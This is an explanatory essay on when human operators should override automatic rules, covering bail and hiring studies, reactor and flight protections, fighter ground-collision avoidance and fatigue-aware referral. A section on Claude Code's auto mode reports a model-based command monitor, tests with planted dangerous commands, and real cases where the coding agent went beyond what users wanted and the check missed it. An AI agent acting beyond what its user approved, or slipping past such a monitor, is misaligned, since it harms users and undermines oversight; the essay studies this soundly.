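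The weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a strong predictor of risk. They were more willing to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. They also overreacted to dramatic cases. After they heard about an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources when setting bail, and less to race.

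Angelova and colleagues call this part of their evidence suggestive, and the survey is small, but it fits Meehl's broken-leg argument. A court that wanted to give discretion only to its best judges could not choose them by seniority or confidence. It would need records of how their decisions turned out, and even the average of 600 cases per judge in this study was too few to identify the best judges reliably.

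### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was less favourable to the algorithm. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed about 1,900 cases in which the judge had to decide whether to require cash bail or release the defendant on a signature. The judge received a risk assessment and its recommendation in about half of the cases, chosen at random.

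Randomising which cases get the assessment lets researchers compare decisions made with and without it, even though some outcomes remain unseen. In a hypothetical example, a judge has the assessment in 1,000 cases and not in another 1,000, and releases 750 people on their signature in each group. Of those released, 90 misbehave in the first group and 100 in the second. Nobody knows how many of the other 250 in each group would have misbehaved if released on their signature. But because the cases were divided by chance, the total number of people who would misbehave if released should be about the same in both groups. If the totals are equal, the first group has ten more such people among those who had to post bail, and so ten fewer who had to post it needlessly. With ten fewer mistaken releases as well, the judge makes 20 fewer errors with the assessment, whatever the unknown total is.

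In the real trial, the assessment made no significant difference to how often the judge was right. No group of cases was decided by the assessment alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate upper and lower limits on how well it would have done. They still concluded that it would have made significantly more errors than the judge, particularly false alarms, about missed court dates and new violent crimes.

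The two bail studies made different comparisons, which may be why their results seem to conflict. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the assessment at the threshold its designers had chosen, whereas Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's threshold to match each judge. An algorithm may rank people by risk better than a judge does and still make more errors because its designers set the threshold too low. In the Dane County cases where the judge did not see the assessment, it recommended cash bail 36% of the time, while the judge required it 25% of the time. The designers may have been strict on purpose because they thought releasing an offender was much worse than requiring bail needlessly, but the simple count of errors treats the two as equally bad.

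Judges who see a recommendation may also hesitate to go against it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, perhaps because judges risked less when a recommendation supported leniency. Researchers therefore see only the overrides that remain after the rule has influenced people, and these are weak evidence of how those people would decide without a rule.

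Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review of the field finds that studies comparing judges with algorithms have mixed results. It also finds that algorithmic advice has so far changed judges' decisions modestly at most, and that there is little evidence on when overrides help.

### Hiring against a job test

Employers also never find out how a rejected applicant would have done. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015, published in a journal in 2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that had started using an online job test. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red. Hiring managers saw the rating but could still choose whom they liked. The work was simple and individual, comparable to data entry or answering calls. The median worker left after 99 days, so the firms mainly wanted people who would stay.

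The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, and people hired with its help stayed about 25% longer. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever one of the 445 managers using the test hired a yellow applicant while a green one remained unhired, or a red one while a yellow or green one remained. They divided the number of exceptions by the most that the applicants and vacancies allowed. This rate averaged 22% and varied widely between managers.

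Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same location who had similar applicants. Managers who overruled the hiring test more often, by one standard deviation, hired people who stayed in the job for about 6% less time. This suggests that managers did not overrule the test only when they knew better.

A manager who makes only a few exceptions may choose them well, so this result doesn't show that the best number is zero. To test individual exceptions, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over one month but who were hired later. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer than the yellow, which could be due to chance. Greens passed over for a red stayed 14% longer than the red, and yellows 12% longer, which is firmer evidence. But the applicants hired later may have been the best of those passed over, which would make the exceptions look worse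 than they were.

Another weakness is that the data include hires but not job offers, so a manager who hires a yellow applicant because every green one has turned the job down will seem to have overruled the test. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues used only groups with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where such cases should be less common.

Output per hour was available for about a quarter of the hires. By that measure, managers who made more exceptions did not hire noticeably more or less productive people, so there was no sign that they had accepted shorter stays in return for better workers.

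Hoffman and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to skilled or complex work. The managers in the study generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to notice and correct their mistakes. A ward sister or chief engineer, who works with new colleagues every day, might do better.

Medical studies offer evidence both for and against overriding guidelines. As Angelova and colleagues report, Abaluck and others found in 2021 that most departures from the guidelines for a common heart rhythm disorder could not be justified by measurable differences in how patients responded to treatment. Finkelstein and others found in 2022 that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medication less than other patients do, perhaps because they know more. If so, some departures that look careless may come from expertise.

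### Clinical and statistical prediction

These results continue a much older line of research, which Meehl's 1954 book made famous. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl distinguish clinical prediction, in which a person considers the evidence informally, sometimes with colleagues, from mechanical prediction, in which a fixed procedure such as an equation combines the evidence. They looked at 136 comparisons of the two and concluded that the mechanical method was almost always at least as good.

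Many of the studies in which mechanical prediction did at least as well as clinical prediction were near-ties. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of studies, and clinical prediction was substantially more accurate in 6% to 16%. In roughly half, neither was much better. This pattern held regardless of the experts' experience, as with the bail judges. Experts also did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, which counts against the view that meeting a person provides information a formula lacks.

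The comparison between clinical and mechanical prediction sets a person's forecast against a formula's, so it doesn't quite test overrides. Someone who overrides has already seen the formula's recommendation and chooses where to depart from it. That should be easier, since anyone without extra information can just follow the formula and do equally well. The bail and hiring studies suggest that many people do worse than the formula even with this option. These people seem to overestimate how often they have useful information that the formula lacks.

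### Approving a coding agent's commands

In bail and hiring, a person can depart from a rule's recommendation. The AI company Anthropic has compared a person with a rule directly, using Claude Code, its program that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. Under manual review, Claude Code asks the user to approve commands that might do harm. In auto mode, a separate language model checks these commands against criteria written beforehand and blocks the ones it classifies as dangerous.

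In the experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work and answered approval requests. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ever ran, whatever the tester answered. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They rejected the command 143 times, or 13.6%, while the automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The published figures also show how often the two agreed:

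| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

In this experiment, requiring approval from both the check and a human who looked attentive would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone.

Planting the command solves the problem of unseen outcomes, because the researchers knew in advance that each one was dangerous. But the experiment counted only the dangerous commands that testers approved, not the harmless ones they rejected. A tester who rejected every request would have scored 100%, so the results do not show whether the testers were bad at recognising danger or too ready to approve. An earlier version of the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic's own staff, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), so that version at least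 was not blocking everything.

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different testers rather than the same people over time. The difference may also come from expectation rather than tiredness. After 50 harmless requests, the testers may have come to expect another, like people watching for rare signals.

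Ordinary users of Claude Code reject only 3% of individual requests, but they reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval before starting work. Anthropic takes the low figure as a sign that many people approve by reflex, but careful users would also approve nearly all requests because most are safe. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design. The contrast suggests that people engage more with a few substantial decisions than with hundreds of small ones, though it can't show that they would catch more dangers that way.

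Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Another model graded the harm.

The 13.6% may not reflect how well people review commands in general, because the testers were not working on their own projects. They had no files to lose and might have assumed that a test environment was safe. A developer about to wipe a company's database has more reason to read the request. Anthropic also had a stake in the result, since it makes the product and wanted to change its default setting, although it published enough detail for readers to see these limits.

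The check is also very different from a limit on a pressure gauge because it has to interpret the user's messages and the agent's commands. Its designers chose the criteria and how strict to be, but applying them to a situation takes something close to judgement. The experiment is therefore good evidence for settling the trade-off in advance and applying it every time, but weak evidence for simple numerical thresholds.

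The check did somewhat worse on real cases than in the experiment. In the March report, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. Because the sample was so small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. The user is the best source of information about what they wanted, because that information is private. The March report acknowledges that the check may be a step backwards for people who review every action carefully, and both reports still advise human review of high-stakes changes to infrastructure.

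### From frequent decisions to rare emergencies

The bail judges, hiring managers and software testers all made many similar decisions, and the rules they competed with came from large numbers of earlier cases. Supporters of operator judgement mostly care about a different situation, one the designers did not foresee. Such cases would have almost no effect on the averages in these studies, even if people handled them perfectly. For example, 20 of the judges' roughly 6,800 overrides could have been as clear as the broken leg, and all 20 could have been right, without changing the results much. The 90% figure is therefore compatible with people being very good at recognising the rare case in which a rule makes no sense.

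The rules would also be weaker in an emergency, because nobody can fit a formula to past cases of an accident that has never happened. Any competent pilot could have recognised that following the computers' response on Qantas Flight 72 would be a mistake, whereas a bail judge who disagrees with a risk score is usually disputing a few percentage points.

On the other hand, several possible causes of people's poor results are worse in emergencies. Operators have less time and less practice, and they may be frightened. The bail judges had hundreds of cases each and did not obviously improve with experience, so it would be surprising if people did better at decisions they face once in a career. They might if their training gives them prompt, reliable feedback on their mistakes, which the judges and managers lacked. Pilots get this feedback in simulators. The operators at Three Mile Island had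 also been trained, but for a different emergency from the one they faced.

The finding about approval requests probably applies best to the long quiet periods before an emergency. An operator who has acknowledged 50 harmless alarms is in much the same position as a tester who has approved 50 harmless commands. The finding applies less well to the minutes after something has obviously gone wrong, when operators are already paying attention.

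Direct evidence about emergencies will be hard to get. Suppose overriding a rule halves the chance of disaster in a certain kind of emergency, from 20% to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 200 emergencies in which operators overrode the rule and another 200 in which they followed it, which is more than any nuclear industry will have.

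Unstable approaches to landing fall somewhere in between, and the bail method might work for them. When a crew goes around, nobody learns how the landing would have ended, but some crews are much readier to go around than others. If an airline's roster assigns crews to flights more or less at random, researchers could compare them as they compared strict and lenient judges. Accidents are too rare for this, so researchers would have to count something more common, such as touching down too far along the runway. For rarer events, they could use simulators, where they can randomly choose which crews have discretion and run the same emergency with and without it. They would still have to allow for the difference Armstrong noticed between crews in simulators and crews on real flights.

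## Ways of dividing authority between threshold and operator

Designers seldom have to give the whole decision to either a person or a rule, although the studies of overrides compare the two. They can let the operator start a protective action but not stop one, let the operator exceed a limit by pulling harder on the controls, or leave only the doubtful cases to the operator. Each arrangement protects against some errors but not others.

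### One-sided override

The operators of a nuclear reactor can shut it down from the control room whenever they think it necessary, even if every instrument reads normal, but they may not block an automatic shutdown once a reading has passed its licensed setting. US regulations adopt an engineering standard, IEEE 603, which requires a protective action to run to completion once it has started and allows only a deliberate act by an operator to return the system to normal afterwards. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, call a device latched if it keeps control in this way until some release condition is met, and unlatched if it hands control back as soon as the danger clears.

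The plant alarm shows what this arrangement gains and loses. The gauge has a best limit of 0.65, and the operator can also hear the machinery. Suppose the operator may raise the alarm when the gauge is below its limit but may not silence it when the gauge is above. The costs per decision are:

| Who can act | Operator's criterion correct | Too high by 1 | Too high by 1.6 | Too low by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
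| Gauge limit of 0.65 alone | 2.16 | 2.16 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Operator alone | 1.45 | 3.10 | 5.25 | 2.59 |
| Gauge limit of 0.65, operator may act earlier | 1.85 | 2.09 | 2.15 | 2.68 |
| Gauge limit of 1.65, operator may act earlier | 1.47 | 2.63 | 3.49 | 2.59 |

With the limit at 0.65, an operator who comes to want more and more evidence can no longer do worse than the gauge alone. But more than half of what a good operator could have saved is lost, because the operator cannot cancel the gauge's false alarms. One-sided override also does not protect against an operator who has become too cautious.

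Raising the automatic limit to 1.65 recovers nearly all of a good operator's savings but protects much less well against a bad operator. A designer who trusts the operators should therefore set the limit higher than one who doesn't. The best setting for a device working alone is usually too low for one that backs up an operator.

#### Rules for stopping an automatic safety action

Dividing authority is harder for emergency cooling than for a shutdown, because somebody eventually has to turn the pumps off. The operators at Three Mile Island turned them off far too early. About a week after the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told the owners of similar reactors that operators must leave the high-pressure pumps running until written conditions were met. One of these required the pumps to have run for 20 minutes and the water in the main cooling pipes to be at least 50°F below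 its boiling point at the current pressure. If that margin disappeared after the operators stopped the pumps, they had to restart them.

This took one judgement away from the operators and gave them a better measurement, the margin to boiling. At Three Mile Island, the water level misled the crew, but the margin to boiling would have shown that the core was in danger.

US regulations allow a plant's staff to break the conditions of its licence in an emergency if the action is immediately needed to protect the public and nothing the licence permits would obviously protect people equally well. A licensed senior operator must approve the action first. This is the kind of emergency exception that the theory of caps left open.

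### When no option is always safe

One-sided override assumes that the designer knows which action is safe. If shutting down can only lose money, there is little risk in letting anybody shut down and forbidding anybody to prevent it. This assumption nearly holds for a lift. Hobbs and colleagues point out that lift doors should almost never fail to detect a person, and that false alarms are tolerable because people can take the stairs.

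A moving vehicle needs room to stop, so the operator can prevent a collision only by acting early enough. The driver of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour can no longer avoid a crash. A vehicle travelling at speed v and braking at a rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. A train that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 200 metres from 20 metres per second and 450 metres from 30. The threshold therefore has to depend on speed as well as distance, because one based on distance alone would be too early for slow trains or too late for fast ones.

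Some vehicles cannot stop, but Hobbs and colleagues note that a fixed-wing aircraft can fall back on circling in a clear area, and a spacecraft on a safe orbit. During take-off, the safer response to an engine failure changes from stopping to continuing within a few seconds. Below a speed that the crew calculates beforehand, they brake; above it, the aircraft would run off the end of the runway, so they must take off on the remaining engine or engines. A right to stop at any time would be dangerous here, so airlines fix the speed in advance and have one pilot call it out.

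The protective action can itself be dangerous. The emergency shutdown button at Chernobyl drove control rods into the reactor, but the rods had graphite sections below the part that absorbs neutrons. Because almost all the rods had been withdrawn, the graphite first displaced water at the bottom of the core and briefly increased the reaction there. An international review in 1992 concluded that this may have set off the final power surge in 1986. Emergency cooling has a milder version of the problem. Pumping in cold water at high pressure for too long can dangerously strain an old reactor vessel, so the rules introduced after Three Mile Island also limited how far operators should cool the reactor.

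Faulty sensors can also turn a safe action into an unsafe one. Fighter aircraft have a device that rolls them upright and pulls them away from the ground. Hobbs and colleagues explain that if the navigation unit gave this device the wrong attitude for the aircraft, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore made it switch itself off when a system it depends on fails. That protects the pilot from a false recovery but leaves them with no protection from the terrain.

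### Hard and soft flight limits

Airliners with computerised controls have limits on how steeply they can bank, how hard they can turn and how close they can come to a stall. Airbus makes most of these limits hard, meaning the pilot cannot override them with the stick. In normal operation, an A320 will not bank beyond 67 degrees or pull more than 2.5 g (two and a half times the force of gravity) with its flaps up. Boeing made the limits on the 777 soft, so a pilot can exceed them by using more force. Past about 35 degrees of bank, for example, the control wheel pushes back towards a shallower angle, but the pilot can push harder and keep going. 777 pilots can also disconnect the main flight computers with a switch.

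The argument for hard limits is strongest close to the ground. A pilot who suddenly sees a hillside can immediately pull the stick all the way back, and the computers will hold the aircraft near the steepest climb it can manage without stalling. Without such a limit, the pilot has only a few seconds to judge how hard to pull without stalling.

The argument for soft limits is that exceeding a limit is sometimes better than obeying it. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost control over the Pacific and fell about 30,000 feet. The crew recovered it with a pull of about 5 g, twice what Boeing had designed it to withstand in normal service, and landed with a badly damaged tail. At 250 metres a second, pulling out of a 45-degree dive takes roughly 1,200 metres of height at 2.5 g and 450 metres at 5 g. If the ground is 800 metres below, a hard limit of 2.5 g guarantees a crash, while a 5 g pull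 might save everyone or break the wings.

But a hard limit on bank angle would probably have prevented the China Airlines dive, because the aircraft rolled slowly out of control while the captain was concentrating on an engine problem. A fair comparison would count the upsets that hard limits prevent as well as the recoveries they block, though most prevented upsets do not appear in accident reports.

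Both sides have drawn on the 2009 ditching of US Airways Flight 1549 in the Hudson River, which everyone aboard survived. The captain held the Airbus's stick far back in the last seconds, and the NTSB found that the aircraft's stall protection let him do this without risking a stall. It also found that the computers had weakened his final command to raise the nose, so the aircraft hit the water slightly harder than it might have.

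Hard limits depend on accurate sensors, as the dives on Qantas Flight 72 showed. Airbus pilots can disable a protection that activates wrongly, but they can't overpower it by pulling harder. In 2014 two frozen sensors on a Lufthansa A321 made the computers lower the nose, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The crew consulted engineers on the ground and shut off two air data units, which removed the protection. European regulators soon made a similar procedure mandatory. The crew had to understand what was wrong before they could override the protection, whereas a soft limit would have let them overpower it immediately.

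When the flight computers detect unreliable data, they drop the hard limits. This happened to Air France Flight 447 in 2009, after ice blocked its airspeed sensors. The crew stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Young and Stanton attribute the loss fundamentally to a mismatch between how the crew understood the situation and how the automatic systems represented it. Because the stall limit had protected pilots for years, they had little practice in avoiding stalls themselves when it was removed.

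### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls fighter aircraft away from the ground. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. When a recovery started at that moment would only just clear the ground by the required buffer, the F-16's version rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground had caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

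In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona fainted in a turn of nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the F-16 dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while an instructor in another aircraft shouted at the student to recover. The system pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Operator discretion could not have helped this pilot. Fainting of this kind lasts 12 seconds on average, with another 15 seconds of recovery, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025).

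#### Acting late

The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Fighter pilots fly low and dive at targets on purpose, which a more sensitive system could mistake for an impending crash. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off, so a more sensitive system could have saved fewer people.

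To find out how late the automatic recovery system could act, engineers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground at various speeds and angles and start a hard recovery when they felt they had to. The engineers measured how much time was left at that point before a recovery would just scrape the ground. They settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds, because a pilot who knew about the danger would already have pulled up by the time less than that remained.

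Waiting this long gives the system information that no sensor provides, because a pilot who has still not reacted is probably unaware of the danger. Suppose pilots make 100,000 steep dives, and in ten of them the pilot is unconscious or disoriented. If the system acted five seconds before the last possible moment, when a fifth of alert pilots had not yet begun to pull up, it would needlessly interrupt about 20,000 dives. If only one alert pilot in 100,000 waits until the last 1.5 seconds, acting then would needlessly interrupt about one. The system would still save all ten pilots, provided that its map and prediction are accurate enough to leave so little room.

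#### What the pilot may change

The pilot can choose between a normal mode and a "min" mode, which allows very low flying with smaller buffers and less protection. The designers set these two trade-offs, and the pilot chooses the one that suits the mission. The pilot can also turn the system off, and researchers found that having this option made pilots trust it more.

Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* explains that the pilot can end a recovery in progress at any time, and that a disoriented pilot can start one by hand. Reactor operators, by contrast, may not suppress a trip. Letting the pilot interrupt a recovery makes sense because a sudden climb can itself be dangerous, for instance when another aircraft is directly above, and because an unconscious pilot cannot cancel the recovery. It still carries a risk, since a disoriented pilot who is awake could fight the recovery.

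#### How many pilots it has saved

The Air Force's published count, from 2022, is 12 F-16s and three F-22s, and The Aviationist still cited it in November 2025. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots on an undated page. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, also undated, gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The current figure may be higher.

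The three F-22 saves are disputed. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that Lockheed accepted only one as certain. In one of the others, the system only sounded an alert, and the pilot recovered the aircraft 1,430 feet above the sea. The Air Force counted it because the pilot had been disoriented and would probably have gone below the permitted height or hit the water without the warning. Unlike the F-16's system, the F-22's uses a fixed minimum altitude that the pilot sets, and it recorded too little data for Lockheed's usual analysis. With the F-16, engineers can reconstruct the flight path and check whether the aircraft would have hit the ground. This makes these counts better evidence than most stories about safety devices, though they don't include any accidents the system may have caused or failed to prevent.

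Other aircraft are getting similar protection. The US Navy tested a related system for older F/A-18s, including 16 flights over desert and mountains to check for false activations, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025). The Navy will also begin installing Auto GCAS on its newer F/A-18s, according to another Aviation Week report. These aircraft already warn the pilot about terrain, but the Navy acknowledges that automatic recovery could have prevented several fatal crashes over the past two decades.

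Young and Stanton generally oppose dividing a task between a person and a machine, but they make an exception for narrow tasks that need a response beyond human limits. Auto GCAS seems to fit that exception. The pilot flies the aircraft the whole time, so the skill doesn't fade, and nobody has to watch a machine in case it fails.

### Passing doubtful cases to a person

In selective referral, a rule decides the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to a person. Suppose software estimates the chance p that a pump is faulty. As before, stopping the pump costs 30 units and letting a faulty one run costs 200. Asking an engineer, who is always right, costs 5.

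If p is the probability that a pump is faulty, running it without asking costs 200p on average, and stopping it costs 30. Referring the case to an engineer costs 5 + 30p on average, because the engineer stops only the faulty pumps. Referral is therefore the cheapest choice when p is between about 3% and 83%. Outside that range, the software should decide alone.

| Engineer's error rate | Average cost of referral | Range of p worth referring |
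|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 + 30p | 3% to 83% |
| 20% | 11 + 58p | 8% to 33% |
| 40% | 17 + 86p | about 15% only |

As the engineer becomes less reliable, the range of cases worth referring shrinks, and at an error rate of just over 40% no case is worth referring. If reviewers tire, a fixed referral range that suits the first hour will send them too many cases in the last hour.

#### Referral that allows for fatigue

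Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a referral system around this idea. They assume that a person's accuracy w depends on ρ, the number of cases referred so far in a session of L cases. It first rises from a starting level w₀ to a peak, and then falls along an S-shaped curve towards a base level:

w(ρ) = w₀ + (w_peak − w₀) × (ρ / aL)² during the warm-up, up to ρ = aL

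w(ρ) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp[k(ρ − bL)]) after that

Here a and b set when the peak and the midpoint of the decline occur, and k sets how steep the decline is. With one of the example settings and a session of 200 cases, accuracy starts at 90%, reaches 100% after ten referrals, then falls to 85% after 75 and about 72% after 100.

The software either classifies each image itself or refers it to the person, based on the image and how many cases the person has already handled. Each referral makes the simulated person a little more tired (or, early on, better warmed up), so the choice also depends on whether the case is worth the effort it will use up. The software learns this by trial and error over many simulated sessions. A penalty rises whenever it refers more or fewer cases than the designer intended, which keeps the share of referrals within a set band.

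Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four collections of images, including everyday photographs and microscope slides of colon tissue. They averaged accuracy over the full range from sending every image to the person to sending none. On the photographs, their method scored 74.0, against 71.0 for the best existing method. On the other three collections, it led by 0.9 to 1.5 points. When every method had trained on the fatigue pattern used in the test, its lead on the photographs was 0.8 points for people who hardly tired, 3.8 for normal fatigue and 5.0 for rapid fatigue.

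When the simulated people stayed accurate throughout, dividing the cases between them and the software did no better than giving every case to whichever performed better alone. The benefit of referral in these experiments therefore comes largely from managing fatigue.

These tests used a simulated person who made random mistakes at the rate set by the curve, and an image that confused the software was no harder for the person than any other. Real doubtful cases are often difficult for everybody, so the tests probably make referral look better than it is. To check against real behaviour, Zhang and colleagues took a curve from a 1997 study of mammogram readers, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, and applied it to the colon slides. Their method again performed better, but the individual decisions were still simulated. The "rapid" pattern, in which accuracy falls from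 above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases, is also far more severe than the Swedish helpline data suggest.

Selective referral can also fail when conditions are new, because the software may fail to flag an unforeseen condition as doubtful. If its estimate for a pump with a novel fault is 1%, nobody will ask the engineer. Passing a small random sample of the apparently clear cases to a person would catch some of these mistakes, at a cost of 5 units per case in the pump example.

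### Waivers, logs and review dates

A threshold can be strict during an operation and still be open to change between operations, when people have time to reconsider it. An airline does this with its minimum equipment list, which states in advance which broken items an aircraft may fly with and for how long, often three or ten days. The captain can refuse to fly an aircraft that the list permits but cannot extend a deadline because a flight is full, so this is another one-sided override.

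A deadline on waivers matters because a waiver without one can replace the rule. Before the Challenger accident, NASA's booster manager, who was also responsible for getting the boosters ready to fly, waived the launch constraint on the O-rings for flight after flight. A better procedure would have given the decision to someone who wasn't responsible for the schedule, required new evidence for each waiver, and ended the waiver after one flight unless someone made the case again. Even this procedure helps only if the person deciding is willing to refuse a waiver.

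#### What overrides reveal

A log of overrides can help reviewers tell whether a threshold is badly set or an operator's judgement has drifted. To be useful, it has to record the reading, the conditions, the operator's reason and what happened afterwards.

If five controllers each override about 60 warnings, nearly all on freezing mornings, and inspectors find nothing wrong with the machine on those days, the threshold or its sensor is probably at fault, and the designers should add temperature to the rule. If four controllers override about 20 warnings each and the fifth overrides 90, the fifth deserves attention, because chance alone would seldom move a count of 20 by more than about eight. The fifth controller may have become too ready to override, may work the shift when the sensor malfunctions, or may know the machine better than the others. Comparing controllers on the same shift and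 at similar readings would rule out the sensor explanation, and following up the overridden warnings would test whether the fifth controller knows the machine better.

A slow rise from 20 to 60 in all five records is harder to interpret. Comparing the controllers with each other won't help if they have all drifted together, as NASA's engineers did. The designers need an outside standard, such as inspections after each override or planted test cases like the dangerous commands in the Claude Code experiment. The readings can also help. If controllers used to override only when readings were just above the limit and now do so when they are well above it, they are accepting more risk. More overrides at the same readings may instead mean that the machine has changed.

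Small changes take a long time to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise in the override rate from 10% to 15%, the designers would need about 700 warnings before the change and 700 after. One controller would take seven years to provide them, and all five together would take about a year and a half, so any changes seen in a monthly review would mostly be noise.

Logs can also show that a threshold has stopped working. Airline records, for example, show that crews nearly always continue unstable approaches. People may stop recording overrides honestly if managers use the log to punish them, so an organisation that wants to learn about its thresholds has to treat most entries as information about the rule.

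### Choosing an arrangement

The table shows when the case for each arrangement is strongest, assuming designers have set the limits sensibly.

| Arrangement | Time to decide | Protective action | Sensors | Novel conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided override | Any, including seconds | Nearly always safe, and easy to reverse | Good enough to limit false alarms | Helpful if the operator can act early |
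| Hard limit | Seconds or less | Safer than exceeding the limit in almost every case | Very reliable, with backups | Rare |
| Soft limit | Long enough to notice and resist | Sometimes worse than exceeding the limit | Occasionally wrong | More common |
| Late automatic recovery | Too little for a person who is unaware | Disruptive but brief | Precise enough to wait until the last moment | Rare, or the pilot can interrupt |
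| Selective referral | Minutes or more | Can wait for an answer | Able to recognise doubtful cases | Common only if the software can recognise them |
| Waiver between operations | Days or more | Can stay in force during the review | Good records | Found in one operation and handled before the next |

The time available is often the first constraint. Referring a decision to a reviewer is useless if the danger arrives first, and a soft limit does little to help a pilot who has fainted. When there are minutes to spare, it matters more how hard the protective action is to undo. Stopping a conveyor belt for five minutes is easy to reverse, so anyone nearby can have the right to do it. Abandoning a Moon landing is hard to reverse, which is one reason NASA prepared that decision so carefully.

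The case for letting an operator suppress a device is stronger when its sensors are poor, but only if the operator has some independent way of knowing that the sensors are wrong. The Qantas captain had standby instruments. An operator who sees only the same faulty reading gains nothing from a right to override the device.

Authority is hardest to divide when novel conditions are frequent, especially when there is little time. A hard limit may be wrong, a referral rule may not cover the case, and the operator may need ten minutes to understand it. Designers can instead try to change the operation by running it more slowly, keeping larger reserves or adding points at which people must decide whether to continue. These changes give people more time, so a rested person might make a good decision where nobody could have before.
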